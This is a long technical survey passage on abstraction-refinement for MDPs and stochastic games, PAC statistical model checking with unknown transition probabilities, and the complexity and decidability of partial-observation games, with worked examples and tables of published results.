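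### Menu-based abstraction

Menu-based abstraction reverses the order of the two choices. The agent first picks a move from all those that occur in the block, and the selector then picks the state. According to *MeGARA* (2014), which uses the method for systems with random waiting times, the play goes to a trap state if the agent's move is not available in the selected state. When the agent is trying to reach a goal, the trap must count as a failure for the lower bound to be valid.

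Suppose a block contains two states, each with a left and a right door. Only the left door leads to the goal in one state, and only the right door does in the other. The wrong door means failure. In the game-based version, the agent learns the state before choosing a door, so it picks the correct one and the lower bound is 1. In the menu-based version, the agent chooses first and the hostile selector then picks the state in which that door is wrong. The lower bound is therefore 0, although the agent would always succeed in the real model.

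| Abstraction | Order of choices in a block | Lower bound uses | Two rooms | Two doors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game-based | Selector, then agent | $\min_s\max_a$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| Menu-based | Agent, then selector | $\max_a\min_s$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| Plain | One player makes both | $\min_s\min_a$ | 0 | 0 |

The upper bound is the same in all three, 0.9 for the rooms and 1 for the doors.

The menu takes less computation to build than the game-based version. To construct the game-based version directly from a program, a tool must compute which combinations of moves occur together in a single state, and the number of combinations can be exponential in the number of the program's commands. Wachter and Zhang's version, called parallel abstraction, takes no more computation to build than the plain abstraction and still gives both bounds.

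*Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (2017) uses the order of play from menu-based abstraction, in which the agent chooses an action before the opponent chooses the concrete state. This order suits agents that must act without seeing which state they are in. The section on hidden information discusses such agents.

### Where to split

*A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2010) automates the choice of blocks. The program starts with three blocks, one each for the initial states, the target states and everything else. It solves the game for both bounds. Wherever the hostile and friendly selectors choose differently, it splits the block into the states that match the hostile choice, the states that match the friendly choice and the rest.

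If the bounds differ anywhere, the selector's choices in the two solutions must differ in at least one block. Otherwise, the agent would face the same MDP both times and get the same value.

This rule can separate states unnecessarily when several options are equally good for the selector. A second rule, value-based refinement, uses all the best options. It splits a block into four groups: states that are best only for the hostile selector, only for the friendly one, for both, or for neither.

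Every round splits at least one block, so on a finite MDP the process ends at the latest when each state has its own block. It also ends on an infinite MDP if merging all bisimilar states would leave a finite model, because neither rule separates bisimilar states that began in the same block.

The final model may not be small. Suppose a token must pass through 1,000 positions in a row, and each move destroys it with probability 0.001. The value at the first position is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37. If all the positions are in one block, the friendly selector picks the last position, which gives an upper bound of 0.999. The hostile selector always picks an earlier one, so the token never leaves the block and the lower bound is 0. The program then splits off the last position, then the one before it, and so on. The lower bound at the first position stays at 0 until the 999th split, when every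 position has its own block. An abstraction can drop a variable without loosening the bounds much only if the answer hardly depends on that variable.

### How much smaller the models get

Kwiatkowska and colleagues divided the states of a Zeroconf model into blocks by hand, recording only whether an address is free or taken and how many devices have yet to receive a message. With eight existing devices and 64 addresses, this reduces 838,905 states to 881 blocks. The number of blocks grows linearly with the number of devices and does not depend on the number of addresses.

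The shortest expected time to get an address in that model is 8.145 seconds, between bounds of 8.109 and 8.219. The smallest probability of ending up with a free address is 0.99998722, between bounds of 0.99993776 and 0.99999984. The corresponding probability of failure is $1.3\times10^{-5}$, and its bounds are much further apart in relative terms, at $1.6\times10^{-7}$ and $6.2\times10^{-5}$. A verifier who relies on the abstraction would have to assume a failure rate almost five times the true one.

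The table shows the largest version of each model on which Kattenbelt and colleagues tested the automatic method. They refined until the bounds at the initial state differed by less than one part in 10,000. Times are in seconds, for the refinement rule that they list as the better one for that model.

| Model | States | Blocks, first rule | Blocks, value-based | Total time | Time spent building abstractions | PRISM without abstraction |
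|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 2,092,513 | 1,720 | 855 | 3,300 | 3,287 | 270 |
| Wireless network (WLAN) | 1,295,218 | 5,569 | 3,605 | 4,625 | 4,300 | 90 |
| Ethernet (CSMA/CD) | 2,221,189 | 3,297 | 3,176 | 3,580 | 3,322 | 134 |
| FireWire leader election | 84,152 | 7,956 | 5,572 | 833 | 151 | 25 |
| Randomised consensus | 1,257,216 | 9,987 | 4,144 | 34,133 | 21,837 | 14,956 |

Kattenbelt and colleagues report a reduction of up to four orders of magnitude, but the largest in their results is a factor of about 2,400, for Zeroconf. Value-based refinement always ends with fewer blocks than the first rule, but it can take longer. On the FireWire model it took 2,379 rounds and 7,681 seconds, while the first rule took 203 rounds and 833 seconds.

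PRISM solved all of these models faster without abstraction than the prototype did with it. The prototype builds the whole MDP before merging its states, so it cannot handle a model that is too large to build. Excluding the time spent building the MDP, it would have been much faster than PRISM on Zeroconf (13 seconds against 270) and slightly faster on the consensus protocol, but not on the other three models.

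The bounds in these experiments are also not strictly proved. The prototype computes both with the unsound stopping rule from the previous section, so its upper bounds can be too low. The sound methods described there matter more here because merging states creates loops that the original model did not have.

### Skipping the full model

If a model is too large for any computer to store, a tool has to construct the blocks from the model's description. One way is predicate abstraction, in which the tool chooses a few yes-or-no statements about the variables, such as "the battery is below 10%", and puts all states that agree on every statement into the same block. *Game-Based Probabilistic Predicate Abstraction in PRISM* (Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) does this for models written in PRISM's language. The same group later applied the method to network programs written in C and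 to real-time systems. The model checker Storm also extracts the abstract game directly from the description, so it can analyse infinite models.

More recent work changes when and what to refine. *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik, 2024) refines the abstraction only when the solver explores a new part of the state space, so the method can be used with solvers that visit only part of a model. *Structural Abstraction and Refinement for Probabilistic Programs* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses the threshold question for programs and builds the abstraction from the program's control flow (which statements can follow which).

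### When the original model is a game

If the original model already has an agent and an environment, the selector would be a third player. It can simply join one side. For the lower bound it joins the environment, and for the upper bound it joins the agent, so each bound is the value of an ordinary simple stochastic game. Each block may contain states of only one player. The agent's blocks keep the two equations above, and the environment's blocks use

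$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{lower}(B)&=\min_{s\in B}\min_{a}\sum_{B'}P(s,a,B')\,\mathrm{lower}(B'),\\
\mathrm{upper}(B)&=\max_{s\in B}\min_{a}\sum_{B'}P(s,a,B')\,\mathrm{upper}(B').
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a block contains two gates that belong to the environment. At one gate, the environment can leave the agent with a 0.8 or a 0.3 chance of success, and at the other with 0.6 or 0.5. The environment picks the lower chance at each gate, so the gates are worth 0.3 and 0.5, which are also the block's lower and upper bounds. A friendly selector can choose the better gate for the agent, but it cannot change the environment's move there.

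The proof by value iteration works as before. So does the rule for splitting blocks, because if the selector made the same choices in both solutions, the agent and the environment would be playing the same game and the bounds would be equal. However, computing the bounds takes more computation. For an MDP in which the agent moves, the upper bound needs only an MDP solver, because the selector and the agent have the same objective, but for a game both bounds need a game solver.

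Kattenbelt and colleagues cite a 2005 proposal for refining abstractions of stochastic games in planning problems, but nobody had implemented it by 2010. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) studies merging states in stochastic games, which reinforcement learning researchers call Markov games.

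## What can be guaranteed when the transition probabilities are unknown?

The methods so far need the exact probability of every chance move. Someone testing a real system usually doesn't know these probabilities and can only run the system and count what happens. Any count can be misleading by chance, so no amount of testing gives certain bounds. Testers instead aim for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee. They choose a precision $\varepsilon$ and an error probability $\delta$, and the solver must report an interval that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, contains the value and is narrower than $\varepsilon$.

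The error probability $\delta$ bounds the chance that unrepresentative samples lead to a wrong interval. If the solver returns an interval from 0.70 to 0.72 with $\delta=0.01$, the interval is wrong in at most one test campaign in a hundred. Even when the interval is right, the agent may still fail in up to 30% of plays.

### What one probability costs

Suppose a tester tries the safe route of the gate game $n$ times and records how often it succeeds. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this frequency $\hat p$ is off from the true probability $p$ by $c$ or more:

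$$P\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge c\bigr)\le 2e^{-2c^2n}.$$

For an error below 0.05 with 99% confidence, the tester needs $n=\ln 200/(2\times0.05^2)$, or about 1,060 samples. Reducing the error bound to 0.005 takes a hundred times as many, about 106,000. Keeping the bound at 0.05 but raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes only about 2,900.

### From counts to bounds on the value

The first PAC algorithm for stochastic games with a goal to reach came from Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*. The solver knows the starting state, and in each state it visits it can see who moves and which moves are available. It also knows a number $p_{\min}$ such that no possible transition has a smaller probability. It then works in rounds:

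1. It plays the game many times from the start, 10,000 times per round in the experiments, and chooses the moves of both players. After the first round, it picks the agent's moves with the highest upper bound and the environment's moves with the lowest lower bound.
2. For every transition it has seen, it takes the observed frequency and subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_T)/(2n)}$, where $n$ counts how often it tried the move and $\delta_T$ is this transition's share of the error probability. The result is very likely below the true probability.
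3. It looks for end components, the sets of states in which play can circle forever, and accepts one only after trying the moves that stay inside often enough to make an overlooked exit unlikely.
4. It applies the optimality equations from below and from above with the estimates from step 2, and deflates the accepted components. The estimates add up to less than 1, so it treats the missing probability as certain failure in the lower bound and certain success in the upper bound.
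5. If the two bounds at the start are less than $\varepsilon$ apart, it stops. Otherwise it begins another round with half the error probability of the last, so that the errors of all rounds together stay below $\delta$.

For example, suppose a move leads to the goal or to failure, each with probability 1/2, and five tries have given one success and four failures. With $\delta_T=0.1$ the margin is 0.48. The probability of failure is therefore at least $0.8-0.48=0.32$, and the upper bound on the probability of reaching the goal drops to 0.68. After 500 tries the margin is below 0.05, and the interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55.

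Dividing the error probability among many transitions only modestly increases the number of samples each one needs, because that number depends on the logarithm of the error probability. With $\delta=0.01$ and 10,000 transitions, each transition needs about three times as many samples as a single one would.

### Why the solver needs a smallest probability

Suppose that whenever the environment sends the agent back from the gate, the token instead reaches the goal with some probability $q$. If $q$ is 0, the value of the start is 1/2. If $q$ is above 0, however small, an agent that keeps returning to the gate eventually reaches the goal. The environment then does better to open the gate, and the value of the start is 3/4.

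If $q$ is one in a million, a tester who watches 10,000 returns has a 99% chance of seeing no slip. A solver that treated the loop as an end component would lower its upper bound to 1/2, although the value is 3/4. More samples don't remove the problem, because $q$ could always be smaller. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that PAC guarantees for goals without a deadline are impossible in general unless the tester knows either which transitions exist or a lower bound on their probabilities.

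If the tester knows that $p_{\min}=0.01$, a real slip would go unseen in $n$ returns with probability at most $0.99^n$, so 459 returns without one give 99% confidence. In general, step 3 requires $\ln\delta_T/\ln(1-p_{\min})$ samples of every move that stays inside the component. A tester who knows how many successors each move has does not need these statistics, because once it has seen that many, the move has no others.

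Ashok and colleagues consider $p_{\min}$ a light assumption. It is easy to read off a model written in PRISM's language, and chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates. For a system that nobody has modelled, however, samples cannot confirm an assumed $p_{\min}$.

### How errors build up

Suppose a token must pass twenty chance states in a row, each with its own unknown probability. At each state, a tester sees the token pass 95% of the time in 1,060 samples. Each probability then lies between 0.9 and 1, so the chance of passing all twenty lies between $0.9^{20}\approx0.12$ and 1. Because the errors add up across states, the tester must know each probability to within 0.0005 to know this chance to within 0.01. That takes about 17 million samples per state if the 1% error probability is to cover all twenty.

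Loops make this worse. In the earlier example, a token stays put with probability 0.98 and reaches the goal or fails with probability 0.01 each, so the value is 1/2. After 106,000 samples, the tester knows both small probabilities to within 0.005, but the value could still be anything from 1/4 to 3/4.

Ashok and colleagues prove that enough samples always bring the bounds within $\varepsilon$, but the number in the proof is far larger than these. If each frequency is within $c$ of the true probability, the proof allows the error in the lower bound to reach

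$$2c\cdot i\cdot\left(\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\right)^{i},$$

where $i$ is the length of the longest play considered. For fair coins and twenty moves, keeping this below 0.01 takes about $7\times10^{19}$ samples of each move. The formula multiplies the error by $1/p_{\min}$ at every step, whereas the errors really only add up, as in the row of twenty states. A sharper proof would still give huge numbers for some games, since plays may have to be exponentially long before they come close to the value.

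Ashok and colleagues call their own number infeasible and suggest running the solver for as long as time allows. Whenever it stops, the interval it returns contains the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$, but that interval may be as wide as 0 to 1.

### What the solver achieved

An earlier PAC method for MDPs would have needed about $10^{338}$ steps before its first update on a model with 272 states. Ashok and colleagues ran their method for 30 minutes on a single processor core. The table shows the intervals for the games they tested.

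| Model | States | True value | Interval, number of successors known | Interval, only $p_{\min}$ known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdmsn | 1,240 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0.14 to 1 |
| cloud, N=5 | 8,842 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |
| team formation | 12,476 | 1 | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |
| mdsm, property 1 | 62,245 | 0.989 | 0.903 to 0.999 | 0 to 1 |
| mdsm, property 2 | 62,245 | 0 | 0 to 0.0005 | 0 to 1 |

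They also tested eleven MDPs. When the solver was given the number of successors, 15 of the 16 intervals were narrower than 0.01. When it was given only $p_{\min}$, six were narrower than 0.1 and five gave no information.

The good results are partly due to the choice of models. In all eight cases where the solver found the exact value, that value was 1, and whether a value is 1 depends only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities. Small models can also be hard. On a Markov chain (a model without any choices) with 41 states and a value of 0.7, the solver that knew the successors reported bounds of 0.11 and 0.99.

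Kueffner and colleagues later found a bug in the original program. It did not divide the error probability properly, so some of the published intervals may be narrower than the data justified.

### Looking at the data more than once

Kueffner and colleagues report that most published methods of this kind do not divide the error probability in this way. These methods compute new 99% intervals after every round and stop when the result looks narrow enough. The 99% guarantee holds for a sample size fixed in advance, but the tester decides when to stop by looking at the data. With the usual kinds of interval, a tester who keeps checking will eventually compute one that misses the true value.

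Halving the error probability in each round is sound but wasteful, because it treats every round as a new experiment even though later rounds reuse the earlier samples. Kueffner and colleagues replace the separate intervals with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all contain the true probability.

One way to build a confidence interval for the unknown probability is to give every candidate value $q$ a score that starts at 1. Before each sample, the solver predicts the outcome from the earlier samples. It then multiplies each score by the probability it gave to the observed outcome and divides by the probability of that outcome under $q$. If $q$ is the true probability, its score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever exceeds $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. The solver discards every $q$ whose score exceeds $1/\delta$, and the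 remaining candidates form the interval.

On a set of benchmark MDPs, a corrected version of the 2019 method needed on average 50 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the best new method needed 1.3 times as many. The new method directly tests the average value after a move instead of estimating the probabilities separately. The figures are rough because the comparison counts a run that hits the time limit as twice the worst result. The comparison also includes no games with an environment.

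Better formulas also help when the tester checks the results only once. If 1,060 tries produce no failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.05 on the failure probability, while an exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives 0.005. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) reports that such improvements reduce the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

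### Who plays the environment during the tests?

In the 2019 method, the solver chooses the environment's moves as well as the agent's. Records of ordinary operation cannot replace this, because they may omit some of the environment's moves. If the gate opened on every visit last year, the records would show the agent succeeding 75% of the time and contain no data on a closed gate. The solver's bounds would still be correct, because it treats an untried move as one that might lead anywhere, but the lower bound at the gate would stay at 0 until somebody tried closing the gate.

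A real opponent can also mislead the tester on purpose. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, describe a game that begins in a state controlled by the environment, where one extra move leads straight to the goal. If the environment always makes this move during the tests, the agent wins every time but learns nothing about the rest of the game. After the tests, the environment never makes that move again.

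They therefore let both players explore the game together. Each player runs its own algorithm, sees only its own states and doesn't learn the other's moves. The number of samples depends on what they call the expected conditional distance $L$. For each environment strategy, among the agent's best responses, one reaches the goal in the fewest steps on average, counting only the plays that reach it. $L$ is the largest of these averages over all environment strategies.

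If successful plays take $L$ moves on average, at most a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of them take longer than $2L/\varepsilon$ moves, so the players can cut off each play at about that length. An earlier cutoff can make the agent's chance of success look much too low. Suppose the environment can either give the agent a 0.8 chance of success or make it wait, with a 0.001 chance of reaching the goal on each move. In plays of 100 moves, an agent that is made to wait has a success rate of about 0.1, but with no cutoff it always succeeds eventually, after about $L = 1{,}000$ moves on average.

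For $n$ states and $m$ moves per state, Asadi and colleagues prove a bound on the order of $n^3mL^7/\varepsilon^{10}$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound is polynomial, but with ten states, two moves in each, $L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it comes to $2\times10^{20}$ samples. If the tester knows only $p_{\min}$, the general upper limit on $L$ is $(1/p_{\min})^n$, which is $10^{10}$ for ten states and $p_{\min}=0.1$.

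*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) studies games in which both players move at once and may have separate goals. One learner controls both players and knows which transitions exist. The number of plays it needs grows with $H^4/(p_{\text{reach}}\,\varepsilon^2)$, where $H$ is the length of a play and $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the probability with which the learner can guarantee reaching the least accessible move. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, the method needed between 6 and 43 million plays on games with a handful of states. In the game that took 43 million, random exploration needed 730 million. The estimated values were within 0.005 of the truth wherever there was an exact value to compare with, so the learner kept sampling long after its estimates were good because it could not yet prove that they were.

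### Discounted games need far less

With a fixed discount factor $\lambda$, testers know almost exactly how many samples they need, provided that they have a simulator that can start from any state and try any move. Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Discounted Stochastic Two-Player Games with Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexity*, give an algorithm for turn-based games that uses about

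$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples of each move, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better, since the same lower bound already holds for MDPs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\lambda=0.99$, the largest possible total is 100, and an error of 1 takes about a million samples per move. *Model-Based Multi-Agent RL in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2020) extends the result to players who move at the same time, although its simplest method uses more samples than necessary when there are many actions.

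The formula contains no $p_{\min}$. If a slip in the gate game happens once in a million returns, an agent with $\lambda=0.99$ gains almost nothing by waiting for it, so the tester can safely overlook it. With the simulator, the tester also doesn't have to find a way to reach remote states and can try the environment's moves directly.

### Objectives that run for ever

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) extends the impossibility to every temporal logic objective that no fixed number of moves can settle. For these objectives, no learning algorithm has a limit on its samples that depends only on the number of states, the number of moves, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Such a limit does exist for objectives that a fixed number of moves can settle.

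When a goal has no deadline, no fixed number of samples can guarantee a near-optimal choice. Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms that it can leave only by reaching the goal. In one room, each move reaches the goal with probability $q > 0$, and in the other no move does. For any number of samples $N$, let $q=1/(100N)$. With at least 99% probability, none of the samples reaches the goal, so the agent can only guess which room is better. If it guesses wrong, its probability of success is 0 instead of 1.

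Knowing $p_{\min}$ or $L$ rules out such a game, because either one limits how small $q$ can be. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) uses a similar parameter, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, which describes how quickly a strategy achieves an objective. Knowing this one extra number makes PAC learning possible in MDPs for every objective that a finite automaton can recognise.

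Many reinforcement learning methods instead translate the formula into rewards with adjustable parameters. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the best strategy for these rewards is guaranteed to be the best for the formula only in a limit that the parameters never reach. When the parameter is a discount factor, the reductions in an earlier section give a value close enough to 1 for the two to match, but that value depends on the largest denominator among the transition probabilities, which a tester who can only take samples does not know.

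## What happens when the agent cannot see the whole state?

Suppose the environment decides which of two doors leads to the goal, and the agent then opens one. If the agent sees the decision, it wins with probability 1. If it can't see the decision and always opens the left door, its guaranteed probability of winning is 0, because the environment can choose the right-hand door. If it tosses a coin instead, it guarantees 1/2. No strategy guarantees more, because the environment can toss a coin too.

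In a simple stochastic game, randomness never raises the agent's guarantee, but here it raises the guarantee from 0 to 1/2, provided the environment cannot predict the coin. A program that takes its random numbers from a seed the environment knows is in effect a deterministic agent, so its guarantee is 0.

*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) gives a version of the game in which a wrong guess sends the agent back to the start and the environment chooses again. An agent that tosses a coin each time guesses correctly with probability 1/2 on every try, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. A deterministic agent still cannot guarantee a probability above 0 of reaching the goal, because an environment that knows its strategy can predict every guess.

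### Observations and beliefs

In a partial-observation game, each player sees only an observation, such as "somewhere in the hall", which may fit several states. A player's strategy must do the same thing after any two histories that look the same to that player. The agent's belief is the set of states the play could be in, given its moves and observations so far. If the belief is $K$ and the agent makes move $a$ and then observes $o$, the new belief is

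$$K'=\{t : \text{move } a \text{ can lead from some } s\in K \text{ to } t\}\ \cap\ o.$$

There are three cases, depending on who has a partial view:

- If only the agent does, the environment sees the state and every move. This is the worst case for the agent, so a guarantee proved here also holds against an environment that sees less.
- If only the environment does, the agent can exploit its ignorance. Suppose the agent hides behind one of two doors and the environment opens one to look for it. The agent escapes with probability 1/2 if the environment didn't see it hide, and with probability 0 otherwise. An adversary that cannot see a trained agent's memory also belongs here.
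- If both do, each player may also have to reason about what the other knows.

Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, point out that a game in which neither the agent nor the environment sees the whole state is bounded by the two games in which only one of them has a limited view. If the agent can win when the environment sees everything, it can win the original game. If it can't win even when it sees everything itself, it can't win the original game either.

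*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) describes a reduction for games with a fixed number of steps. The reduction gives the opponent more information without changing what the agent can guarantee. The added information cannot include the agent's hidden moves, because the agent's guarantee in the hiding game would then fall from 1/2 to 0.

### Games without chance

If the game has no chance states and the agent wants to win with certainty, a solver can turn it into a game that both players see completely, with the agent's beliefs as its states. In each round, the agent picks a move, the environment picks one of the observations that could follow, and the formula above gives the next belief. The agent wins when it observes the goal.

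This subset construction is correct because each state in a belief is one the play could have reached. If the agent cannot force a win in the game on beliefs, then each of its deterministic strategies allows a losing play there, and the original game has a play with the same observations that also misses the goal. The environment can produce that play just by knowing the agent's strategy and counting the moves. So when the agent must win with certainty, it makes no difference how much the environment sees.

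A game with $n$ states can have $2^n$ beliefs. The backward search solves the game over beliefs in time proportional to its size. John Reif proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some games. With full information, the problem can be solved in polynomial time.

The 2007 algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues stores only the largest winning beliefs instead of building the whole game on beliefs. This is enough because an agent that can win from a belief can also win from any smaller one by ignoring the extra knowledge. The method can save a lot of memory, though not in the worst case.

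An agent that has no opponent and never observes anything is a little easier to analyse. Its strategy is a fixed list of moves, which a solver can guess one at a time while storing only the current belief. The solver therefore needs only polynomial memory, although the list can be exponentially long.

### Winning with positive probability

In games with chance states, the easiest question is whether the agent can reach the goal with probability above 0, whatever the environment does. *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides* (Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert, 2008) shows that if any strategy guarantees this, choosing every move uniformly at random does too.

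The solver can therefore fix that strategy and check whether the environment can still avoid the goal for certain. The backward search does this in polynomial time if the environment sees the state, but takes exponential time if the environment has a partial view and must use its own beliefs to avoid the goal.

Knowing that an agent can succeed with nonzero probability may be of little use, because that probability can be tiny. An agent that has to guess which of two doors is right twenty times in a row, without retries, succeeds about once in a million attempts.

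### Winning with probability 1

The subset construction fails for the two doors with retries. Because it treats every outcome as the environment's choice, it finds no strategy that guarantees the agent gets through. An agent that tosses a coin still gets through with probability 1.

Bertrand and his co-authors use beliefs differently. They compute a list of beliefs that the agent must avoid:

1. Start with every belief that contains a state from which the environment can keep the agent from the goal for certain.
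2. Forbid the agent any move that could lead to a listed belief. This may leave other beliefs from which the agent can no longer be sure of reaching the goal, so add those to the list.
3. Repeat until the list stops growing.

From any remaining belief, the agent chooses uniformly at random among the moves that are still allowed and reaches the goal with probability 1. In the two-door example with retries, the list stays empty and the agent tosses a coin to choose a door. The algorithm takes doubly exponential time when both players see only part of the state, because the environment's best strategy depends on what the agent believes.

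They also prove that exactly one of three things is true of any such game: the agent can win with probability 1, the environment can prevent a win for certain, or each player has a strategy that wins with positive probability against every opponent. The two doors without retries are an example of the third case. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, a later version of the work, has a similar result for agents that must visit the goal infinitely often.

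The environment may be able to win with positive probability against every agent strategy even when the game's value is 1. In hide-or-run, the agent can get home with any probability below 1. Suppose the environment throws its snowball in round $i$ with probability $2^{-i}$ if it still has it. With probability 0.29 it never throws, and an agent that waits for the throw before running never gets home. If the agent instead runs in some round before the throw, the environment hits it with a probability that is positive but may be tiny.

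### When beliefs are not enough

Now suppose the environment chooses once which door is right and can't change it later. The right door sticks, so it opens with probability 1/2 each time the agent tries it. The wrong door never opens, and the agent can't tell a stuck door from a wrong one.

The agent's belief is always "left or right". A deterministic agent whose moves depend only on its belief tries the same door forever, so it guarantees a winning probability of 0. An agent that alternates between the doors wins with probability 1, but it has to remember which door it tried last. Chatterjee and Doyen use a game of this kind to show that deterministic agents need to remember more than their beliefs.

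Their solution adds a second set to the belief, the obligations. These are the states from which the agent still owes a chance of reaching the goal. In the example, the game works like this:

- At first, both "left" and "right" are obligations.
- The agent tries the left door. If left is right, this had a chance of success, so the agent has met that obligation. Only "right" remains.
- Trying the left door again would leave "right" unmet, so the agent tries the right door. No obligations remain.
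- Both states become obligations again, and the agent starts over.

The agent wins with probability 1 exactly when it can make the obligations run out infinitely often. The resulting game has no random moves, and both players see its whole state. Each original state is outside the belief, in the belief only, or in both the belief and the obligations, so $n$ original states give at most $3^n$ combinations, or about 3.5 billion for 20 states.

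A randomising agent has the same difficulty if it cannot see the results of its own draws. This can happen when a controller sends only the odds to a separate device, which then draws the move. Earlier papers had claimed that beliefs are enough for such agents, but Chatterjee and Doyen found that this is false. They also proved that deciding whether such an agent can win with probability 1 and deciding the same for a deterministic agent reduce to each other in polynomial time.

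A deterministic agent can win more games when it sees everything and the environment doesn't, but it needs even more memory. It can surprise the environment only by basing its moves on past events the environment missed, such as hidden coin tosses, so it may have to remember many of them. Chatterjee and Doyen prove that the memory can grow like a tower of exponentials, $2^{2^{2^{\cdots}}}$, whose height increases with the size of the game.

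The table combines these results with those in *A Survey of Partial-Observation Stochastic Parity Games* by Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger. Some games require the exponential and doubly exponential times listed, except in entries marked "at most".

| Who has a partial view | Agent's strategy | Reach the goal with positive probability | Reach the goal with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent only | Random, sees its draws | Polynomial time, no memory | Exponential time, remembers beliefs |
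| Agent only | Random, does not see its draws | Polynomial time, no memory | Exponential time, exponential memory beyond beliefs |
| Agent only | Deterministic | Exponential time, exponential memory beyond beliefs | Exponential time, exponential memory beyond beliefs |
| Environment only | Random | At most exponential time, no memory | At most doubly exponential time, no memory |
| Environment only | Deterministic | Tower of exponentials in memory | Tower of exponentials in memory |
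| Both | Random, sees its draws | Exponential time, no memory | Doubly exponential time, remembers beliefs |
| Both | Random, does not see its draws | Exponential time, no memory | Finite memory, at least a tower; complexity open in the survey |
| Both | Deterministic | Finite memory, at least a tower | Finite memory, at least a tower; complexity open in the survey |

Carayol, Löding and Serre (2015), in *Pure Strategies in Imperfect Information Stochastic Games*, consider an environment that sees at least as much as the agent but not necessarily everything. Answering the question then takes doubly exponential time for deterministic agents.

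### Questions that no algorithm can answer

The threshold question is in NP and coNP when both players see the state, but it becomes undecidable when the agent has only a partial view. It is undecidable even without an adversarial environment, when the model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only observations.

In a POMDP, a solver can still approach the value from below by allowing the agent more and more moves, as in value iteration. But it has no upper bound that also converges, since a much longer plan might always turn out to be much better. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2003 proof that no algorithm can even approximate the value to within a non-trivial constant. Even when the best success probability is guaranteed to be either almost 1 or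 almost 0, no algorithm can determine which in every case.

The classic Tiger problem shows why reaching probabilities near 1 is a separate question from reaching probability 1. The agent must choose between two doors, but it may listen first, and each time it hears the correct answer with probability 0.85. If it listens until one door is ahead by three reports, it chooses wrongly with probability 0.5%. With a lead of five, this falls to 0.02%. By waiting for a larger lead, the agent can bring its probability of success as close to 1 as it likes, but never to exactly 1. This is easy to see in such a small example, but no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether the agent can get arbitrarily close to 1.

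The next table compares two agents: one that sees the whole state and faces an adversarial environment, and one that sees only part of the state and faces only chance. The rows on rewards come from *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Full view, with an environment | Partial view, chance only |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with probability 1? | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
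| Reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1? | Polynomial time | Undecidable |
| Reach it with probability at least $p$? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |
| Meet a parity objective with probability 1? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |
| Expected discounted reward above $c$? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable, but a solver can approximate the value |
| Expected long-run average reward above $c$? | In NP and coNP | Undecidable |

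In the discounted row, the difficulty lies in games whose value is exactly $c$, because there the solver's bounds never settle the question.

No algorithm can decide even whether a deterministic agent can avoid a bad state with positive probability. Carayol and colleagues prove this with hide-or-run, but with the agent as the thrower. To win with positive probability, the thrower must throw at random, with probabilities that shrink fast enough that it may never throw. A deterministic thrower can only get this randomness from the game's chance states, so they attach a blind POMDP to supply it. The thrower can then win with positive probability exactly when the POMDP's success probability can get arbitrarily close to 1, which is also undecidable.

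### Ways around undecidability

One remedy is to limit the length of the play. If an agent with a partial view faces only chance and the number of steps is at most the number of states, the threshold question for the expected total reward is PSPACE-complete, so it is decidable but probably hard. Latha and colleagues show that it stays decidable when the agent also plays against an environment.

Another approach is to limit the agent to finite memory. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) studies whether an agent with some finite amount of memory can meet a parity objective, with probability 1 or with positive probability, against an environment that sees everything. Deciding this takes exponential time, and exponential memory is enough for the agent. Every real controller has finite memory, so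 the restriction excludes no controller that could be built.

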